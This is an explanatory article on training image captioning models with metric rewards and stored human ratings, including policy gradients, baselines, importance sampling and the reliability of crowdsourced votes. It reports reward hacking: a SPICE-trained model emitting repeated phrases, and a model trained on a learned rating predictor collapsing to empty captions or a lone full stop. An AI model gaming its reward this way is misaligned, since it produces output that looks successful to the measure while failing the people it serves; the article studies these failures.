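# Training image captioning models on stored human ratings

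## Why are captioning models trained on one thing and judged on another?

Image captioning systems automatically write a short description of a picture, usually a single sentence. Search tools can use these descriptions to find images, and screen readers can read them aloud to blind people. Since about 2014, the usual captioning system has been a neural network that learns from a large collection of pictures with human-written captions. Researchers evaluate its captions by asking people to rate them.

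Those ratings cost money, and most research groups only average them. Sharma, Levinboim and colleagues (2019) used them for training in *Reinforcing an Image Caption Generator Using Off-Line Human Feedback*. The team, from Google and the South Korean universities POSTECH and Seoul National University, took about 130,000 captions that earlier models had written and people had already rated. They then adjusted a captioning model to write more like the well-rated captions and less like the badly rated ones. This was difficult because a model can write an enormous number of captions for one picture, while the data held only about 4.5 per picture and the team could not collect new ratings during training. Training only on captions with real ratings raised the average share of raters who called a caption good from 66.2% to 68.4% on 1,000 new images. The team also trained a second model to predict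 the rating of any caption, but using its predictions brought no gain. When they gave the predicted ratings more weight, the captioning model ended up writing the same caption for every picture, either an empty string or a lone full stop, which the predictor scored above 0.9 out of 1.

### A caption as a chain of word choices

A captioning model gives a probability to every possible caption $c$ of an image $I$, written $p(c|I)$, and it builds that number one word at a time. In Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014), in *Show and Tell*, an early system from Google, one neural network turns the picture into a list of numbers. A second network takes those numbers and computes, for each word in its vocabulary, the probability that the caption begins with it. Given a first word, it does the same for the second, and so on until it reaches a special stop word. The probability of the whole caption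 is the product of the steps:

$$p_\theta(c|I) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(w_t \mid I, w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the word at position $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the two networks. A program can generate a sentence by drawing each word at random according to these probabilities (sampling), taking the most likely word every time (greedy decoding), or extending several promising partial sentences in parallel and keeping the best (beam search).

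Vinyals and colleagues chose $\theta$ so as to make the human-written captions in their training data as probable as possible:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{(I,c)} \log p_\theta(c|I)$$

This is maximum likelihood training, which many papers call cross-entropy training after the equivalent loss. The logarithm turns the product of word probabilities into a sum with one term for each word. Each term rewards the model for giving high probability to the next word of a person's caption, given the picture and the words before it. This training requires only pictures with captions, which are plentiful. MSCOCO, the standard collection in this field, has five captions for each of about 120,000 images. Conceptual Captions, which Sharma and colleagues used, has some 3.3 million images from the web, with captions derived from their alternative text.

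Maximum likelihood training gives every caption in the data the same weight, so the model learns from poor captions as well as good ones. In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) had people rate 505 of MSCOCO's own captions, and the raters called 13% of them bad. A few of those looked fine to the researchers, but one described "an image image of a modern kitchen" and another mentioned "pants" in the flat bed of a truck.

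The training data contains none of the bad captions that a model would write. Probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of one caption lowers that of others, but the formula doesn't separate good captions from bad ones among those others. It treats a fair paraphrase that nobody happened to write the same as a sentence that turns the dog into a cat, because both are absent from the data. If the model habitually makes a mistake that it rates as highly likely, no term in the sum singles out that mistake. Sharma and colleagues hoped low ratings would supply this missing information.

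Another mismatch is that the model continues sentences people began during training, but continues its own in use. One odd word can then lead it into text unlike anything it was trained on. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues called this exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015).

### What BLEU, CIDEr and SPICE compare

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers score captions with formulas in their day-to-day work. These formulas compare a new caption with several human-written captions of the same picture, called references, but don't use the picture itself.

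BLEU comes from machine translation. It measures the share of a caption's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in a reference, and combines the four shares into one number. A penalty stops very short captions from scoring well. A repeated word counts as a match only as many times as it occurs in a reference.

CIDEr (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) also compares runs of one to four words, but weights each run by its rarity. The weight includes the logarithm of the total number of images divided by the number of images whose references contain that run, so "on a" gets very little weight and "bald eagle" gets much more. The weights turn each sentence into a vector, and the score is the average cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) between the caption and its references. Vedantam and colleagues wanted to measure how close a caption comes to what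 most people would write, which they distinguished from what people prefer: "What humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like." They also expected people to train models to score well on the metric, and offered a more robust version, CIDEr-D, that penalizes repetition and unusual length.

Captions from maximum likelihood training do well on both BLEU and CIDEr. On MSCOCO, the model of Vinyals and colleagues scored 27.7 on BLEU and 85.5 on CIDEr, while human captions scored 21.7 and 85.4. But human raters, judging captions for a different collection of pictures called Flickr8k, gave the model's captions an average of 2.37 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the human captions 3.89.

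Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *SPICE*, blamed the matching of word runs. "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field" share five words in a row and describe nothing in common. SPICE therefore breaks each sentence down into small facts: there is a girl, the girl is young, the girl is on top of the court. It does the same for all the references together and compares the two lists. Precision $P$ is the share of the caption's facts that occur in the references, recall $R$ is the share of the references' facts that occur in the caption, and

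$$\text{SPICE} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a caption states six facts and four of them match facts in a reference list of ten, its precision is $P = 0.67$, its recall is $R = 0.4$, and it scores 0.5.

Anderson and colleagues tested SPICE on data from the 2015 COCO Captioning Challenge, where people had judged captions from fifteen competing systems along with a set of human captions. They correlated each metric's score for a system with the share of its captions that people found at least as good as a human one. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The correlation was 0.88 for SPICE, 0.43 for CIDEr and 0.05 for the four-word version of BLEU.

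These figures are dated and rest on sixteen data points from 2015. One of the sixteen is the set of human captions, which CIDEr ranked seventh, and this must account for some of CIDEr's poor showing. Each data point is also an average over 1,000 images, which smooths out many errors. On single captions from Flickr8k, SPICE's advantage nearly vanished. It scored 0.45 and CIDEr scored 0.44 on a different, rank-based coefficient, by which human raters agreed with one another at 0.73. Training works on single captions, so the single-caption results are more relevant to anyone who wants to train a model with a metric.

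### From a score to a training signal

Ordinary neural network training cannot optimize CIDEr directly, even when people will judge the model by it. Training depends on how the score changes when $\theta$ changes by a tiny amount. But a tiny change in $\theta$ either leaves the finished sentence as it was or swaps one word for another, so the score either stays the same or jumps.

Ranzato and colleagues were the first to get round this for captions, with a method from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The reward is the number that training tries to raise: here a metric's score, in the 2019 study a human rating. Instead of the score of one sentence, they optimised the average score of all the sentences that the model might write, each counted according to its probability. That average does change smoothly with $\theta$.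 For one image it is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_c p_\theta(c|I)\, r(c|I)$$

where $r(c|I)$ is the reward for caption $c$. The reward of a given caption does not depend on $\theta$, so the gradient, the direction in which $J$ rises fastest, is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_c r(c|I)\, \nabla_\theta p_\theta(c|I)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because with ten thousand words to choose from at each of ten or more positions the captions are far too many. But the derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta = \nabla_\theta p_\theta / p_\theta$, and therefore $\nabla_\theta p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$. Putting this in,

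$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_c p_\theta(c|I)\, r(c|I)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c|I) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_\theta}\big[ r(c|I)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c|I) \big]$$

The sum has become an average over captions the model writes, and a few samples are enough to estimate that average. Each training step therefore samples a caption from the model, scores it, and moves $\theta$ along $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c|I)$ by an amount proportional to the score. This rule is called the policy gradient ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model's way of choosing). Maximum likelihood training follows the same kind of gradient, but for a human-written caption and without scaling the step by a score.

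As it stands the rule is very noisy. BLEU and CIDEr are never negative, so every caption the model happens to write becomes more probable, the bad ones merely by less. The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, a reference level of reward, and to use $r(c|I) - b$ as the weight. Captions that score above $b$ then become more probable and captions below it less probable. It looks like a change to the goal, but on average it changes nothing, as Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, set out in a few lines:

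$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_\theta}\big[ b\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c|I) \big] = b \sum_c \nabla_\theta p_\theta(c|I) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_c p_\theta(c|I) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all captions sum to one whatever $\theta$ is, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

A made-up example shows how the baseline helps. Suppose a model can write only two captions for a picture, A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and has a single parameter θ, the log-odds of A. Then $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ is 0.1 for A and −0.9 for B. Let B be the better caption, with a reward of 0.8 compared with 0.6 for A.

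| Caption the model samples | Probability | Reward | Step without baseline | Step with b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.06 | −0.01 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.72 | −0.09 |
| Average over many samples | | | −0.018 | −0.018 |

The parameter should fall because B is better, and on average it falls by the same amount in both columns. With the baseline, every step lowers the parameter, whereas without the baseline nine steps out of ten raise it and a rare large step more than reverses them.

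The proof requires that $b$ not depend on the sampled caption, and that captions be sampled from the current model according to the probabilities it assigns them. The second condition makes the method on-policy, meaning it learns from outputs the current model has just produced. An off-policy method learns from outputs drawn from another source, such as older models, and has to reweight them to correct for the difference. The choice of $b$ can matter much more in that case.

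On-policy learning also requires a reward for every sentence the model generates. A formula like CIDEr can always compute one, which is a large part of its appeal. Training then optimises CIDEr as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the good captions people want.

### What came of optimising the metrics

The first results were modest. Ranzato and colleagues found that a model starting from random parameters failed to learn, because it almost never produced a sentence worth rewarding. They instead started from a model already trained with maximum likelihood and applied the policy gradient to the last few words of each sentence, then extended it a few words at a time toward the beginning. BLEU on MSCOCO rose from 27.8 to 29.2.

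Rennie and colleagues, then at IBM, made much larger gains with a better baseline. For each picture, their $b$ is the reward of the caption that the current model writes by greedy decoding. A sampled caption gains probability only if it scores higher than this greedy caption, so they called the method self-critical sequence training. On the official MSCOCO server they raised the best CIDEr score from 104.9 to 114.7 (CIDEr can exceed 100). They used four models together to get that score, so the comparison with the previous leader does not isolate the effect of the training method. Their tests with a single smaller architecture isolate its effect, and are more instructive because the team trained it on each of four metrics in turn. Two of these, METEOR and ROUGE-L, are further measures of word overlap. The top row of the table gives the scores after maximum likelihood training, and the rows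 below give the points gained or lost from there.

| Training target | CIDEr | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| BLEU | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

Each metric is highest when the model is trained on it. Training on CIDEr also raises the other three, which suggests that the captions really do improve in some way. Training on METEOR raises METEOR but lowers the other three below their starting values. This result would be hard to explain if all four metrics measured caption quality.

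Liu and colleagues, at Oxford and Google, used human raters to study the question. SPICE looked like the obvious training target because of its 0.88 correlation with human judgments, so they tried it first. The model produced long strings of repeated phrases. Its caption for a picture of a fire truck included "a red double decker bus on a city street on a street". SPICE measures whether a caption's facts are right but not whether its grammar is, a weakness Anderson and colleagues had pointed out themselves. Raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking, and this is a clear early case of it in captioning.

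The failure also shows that a metric can correlate well with human judgements and still be a poor training target. Liu and colleagues argue that captions people like should score high, and that captions that score high should be ones people like. SPICE met the first requirement but not the second. Its 0.88 correlation came from systems that nobody had trained on SPICE, so it showed how the metric behaves on ordinary captions. Training a model to maximise SPICE favours whichever captions score highest, even if they are not ordinary ones.

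They fixed this by adding SPICE and CIDEr in equal parts, using CIDEr to keep the sentences well formed, and called the sum SPIDEr. For comparison they trained the same model on a weighted mixture of the older metrics (BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE). Three people then rated each caption for 492 test images as bad, okay, good or excellent. After maximum likelihood training, 38% of the captions were rated better than "bad". Both metric-trained models did significantly better than that, so optimising a proxy did produce an improvement people could see. The SPIDEr model beat the mixture model by 4 percentage points, although the mixture model scored higher on every standard MSCOCO metric. Both remained far below the 87% for human-written captions. Liu and colleagues concluded that the standard metrics match human judgement poorly, and pointed out that human captions scored lower on them than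 the winning systems of 2015 did.

Metric optimisation has since become steadier. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (Liang, 2025) samples five captions per picture, rewards each by how far its CIDEr score is above or below the group's average, and limits how far the model can drift from a reference model. This raised CIDEr from 84.3 after maximum likelihood training to 100.0, compared with 97.6 for the self-critical method. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) uses the same update, known as GRPO, with a reward for long descriptions that sums terms for coverage, the middle of the caption, its ending and its length.

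None of these rewards comes from a person who has looked at the picture and the caption. Sharma and colleagues wanted one that did, and they had about 130,000 stored human ratings. The on-policy update could not use these ratings directly, because it needs a reward for a caption the model has just written, and the raters had already finished their work.

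## What do the reused ratings record, and how reliable are they?

Each stored rating is the share of about ten volunteers who answered yes to the question "Is this a good caption for the image?" Sharma and colleagues took the ratings from Caption-Quality, a dataset that Google had built for a different purpose. Levinboim, Thapliyal and colleagues wanted a model that could judge a new caption without a human-written reference, so that a product could hide captions that were probably wrong (*Quality Estimation for Image Captions Based on Large-scale Human Evaluations*, 2019). Three of the four researchers who built the dataset also worked on the training study.

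### From photographs to scores

The team drew 16,000 photographs at random from Open Images, a large public collection. For legal and privacy reasons, they removed every photograph in which Google's image software detected a face. Some of the remaining photographs show people, for instance as silhouettes on a beach, but the ratings must cover few portraits.

Several captioning models then described the remaining photographs. All were variants of the Transformer, a standard neural network design, trained by maximum likelihood on Conceptual Captions. They differed in the network that processed the picture and in how many detected objects they received as extra input. Some wrote their captions by greedy decoding and others by beam search, which kept five partial sentences at a time. Eleven models supplied captions for the training part of the dataset.

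The raters were unpaid users of Crowdsource, a Google platform for answering short questions. For each caption, a rater saw the picture and the question, and chose yes, no or skip. According to *From the people, to the people*, Google's page about the platform's public data, hundreds of thousands of people around the world judged captions there, and the results support Chrome's automatic image descriptions.

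Levinboim and colleagues deliberately left "good" undefined. They expected people to interpret the word differently and treated the disagreement as information, because a caption with nine yes votes out of ten is probably better than one with five, which is probably better than one with none.

Ten people saw each pair of image and caption. The team dropped pairs with more than two skips, averaged the remaining eight to ten votes (yes counts as 1, no as 0) and rounded the average $\bar r$ to the nearest eighth:

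$$y = \frac{\mathrm{round}(8\,\bar r)}{8}$$

The rounding loses a little detail. A caption with seven yes votes out of ten gets $8 \times 0.7 = 5.6$, and one with eight gets $8 \times 0.8 = 6.4$. Both round to 6, so both captions score $6/8 = 0.75$.

One photograph in the dataset has these three rated captions:

| Caption | Score |
|---|---|
| vehicles drive through a flooded street | 0.875 |
| automobile model in the rain. | 0.5 |
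| a police car in the middle of the road | 0.125 |

The models learned the odd phrase "automobile model" from Conceptual Captions, which has general terms in place of many proper names. The lowest-rated caption reads as smoothly as the highest-rated one, so a rater has to look at the picture to tell which is better.

### Two sizes for one dataset

The dataset paper and the training study give very different numbers of rated captions.

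| Source | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levinboim and colleagues | 58,354 | 2,392 | 4,592 |
| Sharma and colleagues | about 130,000 | about 7,000 | about 7,000 |

Neither paper explains the difference, but several details suggest that Sharma and colleagues had a larger version. They counted about 72,000 training captions with scores above 0.5, more than the dataset paper's entire training set. At their average of 4.5 captions per image, 144,000 captions would require about 32,000 images, twice as many as Levinboim and colleagues started with. Levinboim and colleagues call their data "v1.0", so they may have released a later version. Narins, Scott and colleagues, in *Validated Image Caption Rating Dataset* (2023), reported that Google's dataset had 140,000 pairs.

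The total of "more than 600k" ratings, still given in the abstract of the dataset paper's conference version (Levinboim, 2021), doesn't fit this explanation well. At a minimum of eight votes per caption, 144,000 captions would have more than 1.15 million ratings, so the reason for the two sizes remains unknown. The difference probably matters little for the training study, because Sharma and colleagues describe the same question, the same ten raters per caption and the same rounding.

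### Rating the same captions twice

Similar models often write the same caption for the same picture, which let Levinboim and colleagues check how consistent the scores were. Two of their models, which volunteers had evaluated four weeks apart, produced identical captions for 509 images. Each of these captions therefore had two scores, almost certainly from different people. The first score minus the second had a mean of 0.015 and a standard deviation of 0.212, and 85% of the differences were no larger than 0.25. Other pairs of models gave similar results. The paper's own examples include a difference of 0.25, where "people walking along the beach" appears twice for one photograph, with scores of 0.25 and 0.5.

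The mean difference of 0.015 is no sign that the volunteers had become stricter or more lenient, because chance alone would typically move the mean of 509 differences with this spread by about 0.009 in either direction.

A standard deviation of 0.212 looks large on a scale from 0 to 1. But ten people are a small sample, and two such samples will differ even if nothing about the caption or the public has changed. Suppose a share $p$ of all volunteers would say yes to a certain caption. The average of ten random votes then has a variance of $p(1-p)/10$. The variance of the difference between two independent averages is twice that, so its standard deviation is

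$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{10}}$$

In the 2019 training study, raters called 66% of the starting model's captions good. (The starting model is the one that Sharma and colleagues trained by maximum likelihood alone.) Putting $p = 0.66$ into the formula gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.66 \times 0.34}{10}} \approx 0.212$$

This is the observed value. Under the same assumption, and with the rounding to eighths included, 86% of the differences would fall within 0.25, compared with the observed 85%. Chance variation in which ten people voted could therefore explain the whole spread.

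The match to three decimals is partly a coincidence. The predicted standard deviation would be 0.224 with $p = 0.5$ and 0.179 with $p = 0.8$. Captions also don't all share the same $p$. Some are so good or so bad that nearly everyone agrees, and their scores vary less. If half the captions had $p = 0.9$ and the other half $p = 0.42$, the average would still be 0.66, but the predicted standard deviation would fall to 0.183. Sampling would then account for about three quarters of the observed variance. Skipped votes could explain some of the rest, since an average of eight votes is noisier than an average of ten.

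The calculation assumed that every caption was equally good, and it still reproduced the published figures. So the size of the differences in the test cannot alone show that the scores separate good captions from bad ones. Showing that would require comparing the size of the differences with how widely the scores vary from caption to caption.

Better evidence of the ratings' reliability comes from models that Levinboim and colleagues trained to predict them. On images not used in training, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the volunteers' scores, which would be practically impossible if the scores were pure noise. For the conference version of the paper, the team also collected more detailed judgements from trained raters, which confirmed that models trained on the volunteers' votes could identify low-quality captions.

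### What ten votes can hide

Levinboim and colleagues concluded that their question yields repeatable scores even though it doesn't define "good". The test supports this for the average scores, but it doesn't show that the volunteers meant the same thing by "good".

The repeat test cannot show why volunteers disagree about a caption. For example, a true but vague caption might score 0.66 because every volunteer is unsure and says yes about two times in three. It might also get that score because two thirds of the volunteers accept any caption without a mistake, while the other third always reject one that leaves out the main subject. Ten new people drawn at random would give the same average with the same spread in either case. To distinguish the two cases, the team would have needed to compare the same people's votes across many captions.

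Agreement among raters also doesn't guarantee that a caption is complete. Narins and colleagues cited two captions from Google's dataset that all ten raters had called good: "audience members at the conference hall" and "street art on the sidewalk". They thought both left out important parts of the picture. They attributed the raters' approval to the yes-or-no question, which gives raters no way to mark a caption as correct but incomplete.

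Narins and colleagues' own dataset uses five levels with written definitions. Raters had to pass a tutorial and then played a game in which they earned points for matching the other players' consensus. The new ratings scored 0.94 on Kendall's W, a measure of agreement where 1 means that all raters rank the captions identically, compared with 0.84 for the older Flickr8k ratings. But the players' pay depended on their points, so some of this agreement may come from people guessing what the majority would say. Narins and colleagues did not calculate Kendall's W for Google's yes-or-no votes, so their result does not show how much a finer scale would have improved those votes.

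Random errors in the ratings do less harm to training than habits most raters share. If about two thirds of people would accept a caption ($p$ = 0.66), a score based on ten votes has a standard error of about 0.15 and comes out at 0.5 or lower about 23% of the time. Two captions whose scores are an eighth apart may well be in the wrong order. These errors raise some scores and lower others, so they largely cancel when a model learns from 130,000 captions. But if most volunteers overlook missing details, every caption with that fault scores too high, and collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't help.

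### The case for reusing an evaluation

Levinboim and colleagues thought it wasteful to throw away the individual ratings once an evaluation had shown which model was better. Sharma and colleagues gave several reasons to train on those ratings.

One reason to use ratings is that rating a finished caption takes less time than writing a new one, and raters need less training than writers. Sharma and colleagues do not quantify the savings, but a team that is going to run the evaluation anyway can reuse the results with no further human work.

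Ratings are also easy to combine, so if one of ten volunteers presses the wrong button, the other nine votes limit the effect of the mistake. There is no comparable way to average ten human-written captions into one better caption.

Sharma and colleagues emphasise the negative examples. Bad captions are easy to make by shuffling words or attaching a caption to the wrong picture, but a trained model would rarely write most of those, so lowering their probability changes little. The captions in Caption-Quality are ones that models produced as their most likely descriptions, using greedy decoding or beam search. A score of 0.125 for "a police car in the middle of the road" therefore marks a mistake to which at least one model gave a higher probability than almost any other caption.

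These examples are more useful if the new model tends to make the same mistakes as the old ones. In the 2019 study it probably did, because the starting model was also a Transformer trained on Conceptual Captions. A model with a different design or different training data might already avoid many of the rated mistakes and make others that nobody has rated.

The way the captions were chosen also limits what the ratings cover. Since every caption was a trained model's preferred output, volunteers rarely had to judge broken or empty text, which later caused problems for the model that learned to predict their scores. The ratings also cover very few of the possible sensible captions.

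## How can a model learn when almost no caption has a rating?

The team behind the 2019 captioning study, Seo, Sharma and colleagues, wanted the captions that their model writes to earn high ratings on average. They wrote this aim as

$$J(\theta) = \sum_I p_D(I) \sum_c p_\theta(c|I)\, r(c|I)$$

Here $p_D(I)$ is the probability of picture $I$ in the rated data, and the reward $r(c|I)$ is the human rating, between 0 and 1. The outer sum runs over the pictures, and the inner sum runs over every caption the model could write. $J$ would reach 1 only if the model always wrote captions that every volunteer called good.

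The objective is the same as in metric training, except that a human rating replaces CIDEr. The same policy gradient would work if every sampled caption had a stored rating, but almost none do.

Each picture has only four or five rated captions, but a model could write many others. Google's *Conceptual Captions* page lists 51,201 distinct tokens (words and punctuation marks) in the training captions, and half of those captions have nine tokens or fewer. That vocabulary allows about $2.4 \times 10^{42}$ different strings of nine tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even the sensible ones far outnumber the rated captions. One photograph in the ratings data has the caption "cat lying on the grass", with a score of 0.75. If the new model writes "a cat lying on the grass", that caption has no score, although most people would presumably judge the two alike.

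Many of the rated captions are also repeats. The training set that Levinboim and colleagues published has 58,354 picture-caption pairs but only 34,532 different captions, because the older models often used the same caption for several pictures.

There are two ways to train the model when few captions have ratings. One is to keep sampling captions from the current model and predict the missing ratings with a second model. Researchers who train systems on human feedback had commonly done this, though usually with people giving new feedback during training. Seo and colleagues built a version that used only the stored ratings and called it OnPG, for on-policy policy gradient. This is the version that collapsed into empty captions. The other way is to draw captions from the rated list, so that each has a real score, and correct for the different probabilities with which the current model would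 have written them. This is the off-policy version, OffPG.

### Correcting for samples from the wrong source

The correction comes from importance sampling, which estimates an average over one distribution from samples of another. Suppose a pollster wants to know how many people in a town support a new road. One resident in ten is over 70, but half of the people in the sample are. If 80% of the older residents and 30% of the others support the road, the true figure is 35%, while the raw sample gives 55%. The pollster can correct this by weighting each answer by the age group's share of the town divided by its share of the sample. Each older person's answer is multiplied by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each other answer by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which brings the average to 35%.

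The same division works for captions. For one picture, the policy gradient with a baseline is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_c p_\theta(c|I)\,\big(r(c|I)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c|I)$$

Let $q(c|I)$ be the probability with which the training program draws caption $c$. Multiplying and dividing every term by $q$ changes nothing:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_c q(c|I)\,\frac{p_\theta(c|I)}{q(c|I)}\,\big(r(c|I)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c|I)$$

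The sum now has the form "probability under $q$ times a quantity", which makes it an average over captions drawn from $q$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim q}\left[\frac{p_\theta(c|I)}{q(c|I)}\,\big(r(c|I)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c|I)\right]$$

A program can estimate this average from $S$ draws:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{p_\theta(c_s|I_s)}{q(c_s|I_s)}\,\big(r(c_s|I_s)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c_s|I_s)$$

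The fraction $p_\theta/q$ is the importance weight. It reduces the contribution of captions that the program draws more often than the model would write them, and increases the contribution of captions that the program draws less often.

The denominator is the probability of drawing the caption from the stored list, which can be computed exactly because the program does the drawing. The formula doesn't use the older models' probability of writing the caption, so nobody has to keep those models or reconstruct their probabilities.

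Importance sampling works for any quantity, as long as $q$ is positive wherever the product of the quantity and its true probability is not zero (Owen, 2018, *Monte Carlo*). In the poll, for example, if the pollster never interviews anyone over 70, no weight can recover their opinion.

### The distribution that supplies the captions

A program that drew only from the rated captions would seem to break this restriction, because the model gives some probability to millions of captions outside the list. Seo and colleagues therefore defined the sampling distribution as a mixture:

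$$q(c|I) = (1-\epsilon)\,p_D(c|I) + \epsilon\,U(c)$$

The first part, $p_D(c|I)$, is the distribution of captions for this picture in the ratings data. If a picture has three different rated captions, each has a probability of 1/3. The second part, $U(c)$, gives every possible caption the same tiny probability. $\epsilon$ is the share of draws that come from the second part. Seo and colleagues say it is much smaller than 1 but give no value.

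Including the uniform part makes $q$ positive for every caption, so the restriction holds. But a caption drawn from the uniform part will almost certainly have no rating, and the formula requires a value of $r$ for it. Seo and colleagues set $r$ to $b$ for unrated captions, which makes the factor $r - b$ zero. These captions therefore contribute nothing to the gradient, whatever their weight.

No reward other than $b$ would be neutral for an unrated caption. A reward of 0 would treat every unrated caption as bad, including excellent ones that no older model happened to write, and a reward of 1 would treat even random strings of words as perfect. The choice of $b$ is a convention for "no information". It isn't based on evidence that unrated captions deserve an average rating, and it affects what the training optimises.

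The exact cancellation also matters because importance weights can be very large. Suppose that $\epsilon$ is 0.01, that $U$ covers all strings of nine tokens, and that the model gives an unrated caption a probability of 0.001. The caption's importance weight would be about $2 \times 10^{41}$, so if $r - b$ were even slightly nonzero, one such draw would ruin the model.

The uniform part has almost no practical effect, because unrated captions contribute nothing by convention. Owen's restriction applies only where the quantity being averaged is not zero. Here that means only rated captions, which $p_D$ already covers. The uniform part makes the formula valid in theory for any reward, but it wastes a small share of the draws.

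### One update by hand

The photograph with the cat has three rated captions in the data of Levinboim and colleagues. The photograph is in the validation part, which researchers use to compare models, not train them, so the example shows only the arithmetic. It uses the real ratings with invented model probabilities. It also sets $b$ to 0.5 and omits the tiny $\epsilon$, so $q$ is 1/3 for each caption.

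| Caption | Rating | r − b | Model probability (invented) | Importance weight | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat in the grass with a dog | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.004 | 0.012 | −0.003 |
| a tiger in the grass | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | −0.000375 |
| cat lying on the grass | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.001 | 0.003 | +0.00075 |

The importance weight is the model probability divided by 1/3, and the coefficient is that weight times $r - b$. If the program draws the first caption, it moves the parameters by −0.003 times $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ for that caption, scaled by the learning rate. Because the coefficient is negative, this update makes the caption less probable.

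The first two captions have the same rating, but the model is eight times as likely to write the caption with the dog, so the push against that caption is eight times as strong as the push against the one with the tiger. The push against the dog caption is also four times as strong as the push toward the good caption. The largest correction therefore goes to the mistake the model is most likely to make, which is where Seo and colleagues hoped low ratings would help.

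The coefficients look small, but they give the right average. If the program sampled from the model, it would draw the first caption with a probability of 0.004 and apply a coefficient of −0.25, which would contribute −0.001 to the average. Drawing it from the list with a probability of 1/3 and applying −0.003 also contributes −0.001. The contributions of the other two captions match in the same way.

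Sampling captions from the model and skipping those without a rating would give the same update on average, but about 181 of every 182 samples would be discarded, because the three rated captions have a combined probability of only 0.0055. Owen gives a rule of thumb that estimating a small probability to within about 10% takes roughly 100 divided by that probability in samples, which here is some 18,000 for a single photograph. The University of Cambridge's *Importance sampling*, a chapter of course notes, illustrates the problem with a curve that is nearly flat except for a few narrow spikes. Ordinary random samples usually miss the spikes and give too low an estimate, and a sampling distribution concentrated around them does much better. The stored list has the same advantage, since almost every draw from it has a rating.

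The same coefficient applies to every word in a caption. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows, for language models in general, that the gradient of a text's log-probability is a sum with one term per word, and the coefficient multiplies each term. The volunteers presumably disliked the first caption because of the dog, but the update pushes down the probabilities of "cat", "in", "the" and "grass" as well as "dog".

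Drawing other captions partly corrects this. "Cat lying on the grass" also begins with "cat", and its coefficient is positive. But with the invented probabilities, the average coefficient for beginning with "cat" over the three draws is still negative, at (−0.003 + 0.00075)/3 = −0.00075. Training on this photograph alone would make the model less likely to begin with "cat", even though the photograph's best caption does. Other pictures of cats may have the opposite effect, and a model can learn which words caused the low scores only by comparing many such captions.

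### Why long texts need a different method

The importance weight contains the model's probability for the entire caption, which is the product of its probabilities for each word. If the model gives each word a probability of one half, a nine-word caption has a probability of about 0.002, and a thirty-word caption about one in a billion. Using this product works tolerably for captions but badly for longer texts.

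Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, faced this problem when they trained models to write summaries, questions and translations. Like OffPG, their method, GOLD, draws texts from a fixed collection and weights them by the probability the current model gives them. These texts were written by people and had no ratings, so Pang and He used a model trained by maximum likelihood to estimate how likely a person would be to write each word, and based the reward on that estimate.

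They didn't know how likely people were to produce each text, so they gave each of the $N$ texts a probability of $1/N$. This made the denominator a constant they could ignore during training. The situation in OffPG is almost the same, because $q$ is about $1/k$ for a picture with $k$ different rated captions, so the weight is roughly $k$ times the model's own probability.

Pang and He found that training with a single weight for each whole text took longer to converge and depended heavily on the settings. They instead gave each word its own weight, which introduces some error but varies less. They also set a minimum weight so that words the model rated improbable could still influence training. GOLD raised BLEU for question writing from 14.2 to 16.1 with one standard model and from 20.7 to 22.0 with a stronger pretrained one. Crowd workers also preferred its output more often than they preferred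 the output of maximum likelihood training. These gains show that training on a fixed collection with model-based weights can improve a text generator, but they are not evidence about learning from low ratings, because GOLD has no bad examples.

A recent theoretical result supports using importance weights for the whole text. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) studied a broad class of updates that learn from another source's outputs. A training rule should at least leave the best possible model unchanged if training starts from it. They proved that, for updates without a penalty for drifting from a reference model, this requires the weights at that point to be proportional to the importance weights of complete outputs. Leaving the weights out, or replacing them with more convenient ones, can make training move away from the best model.

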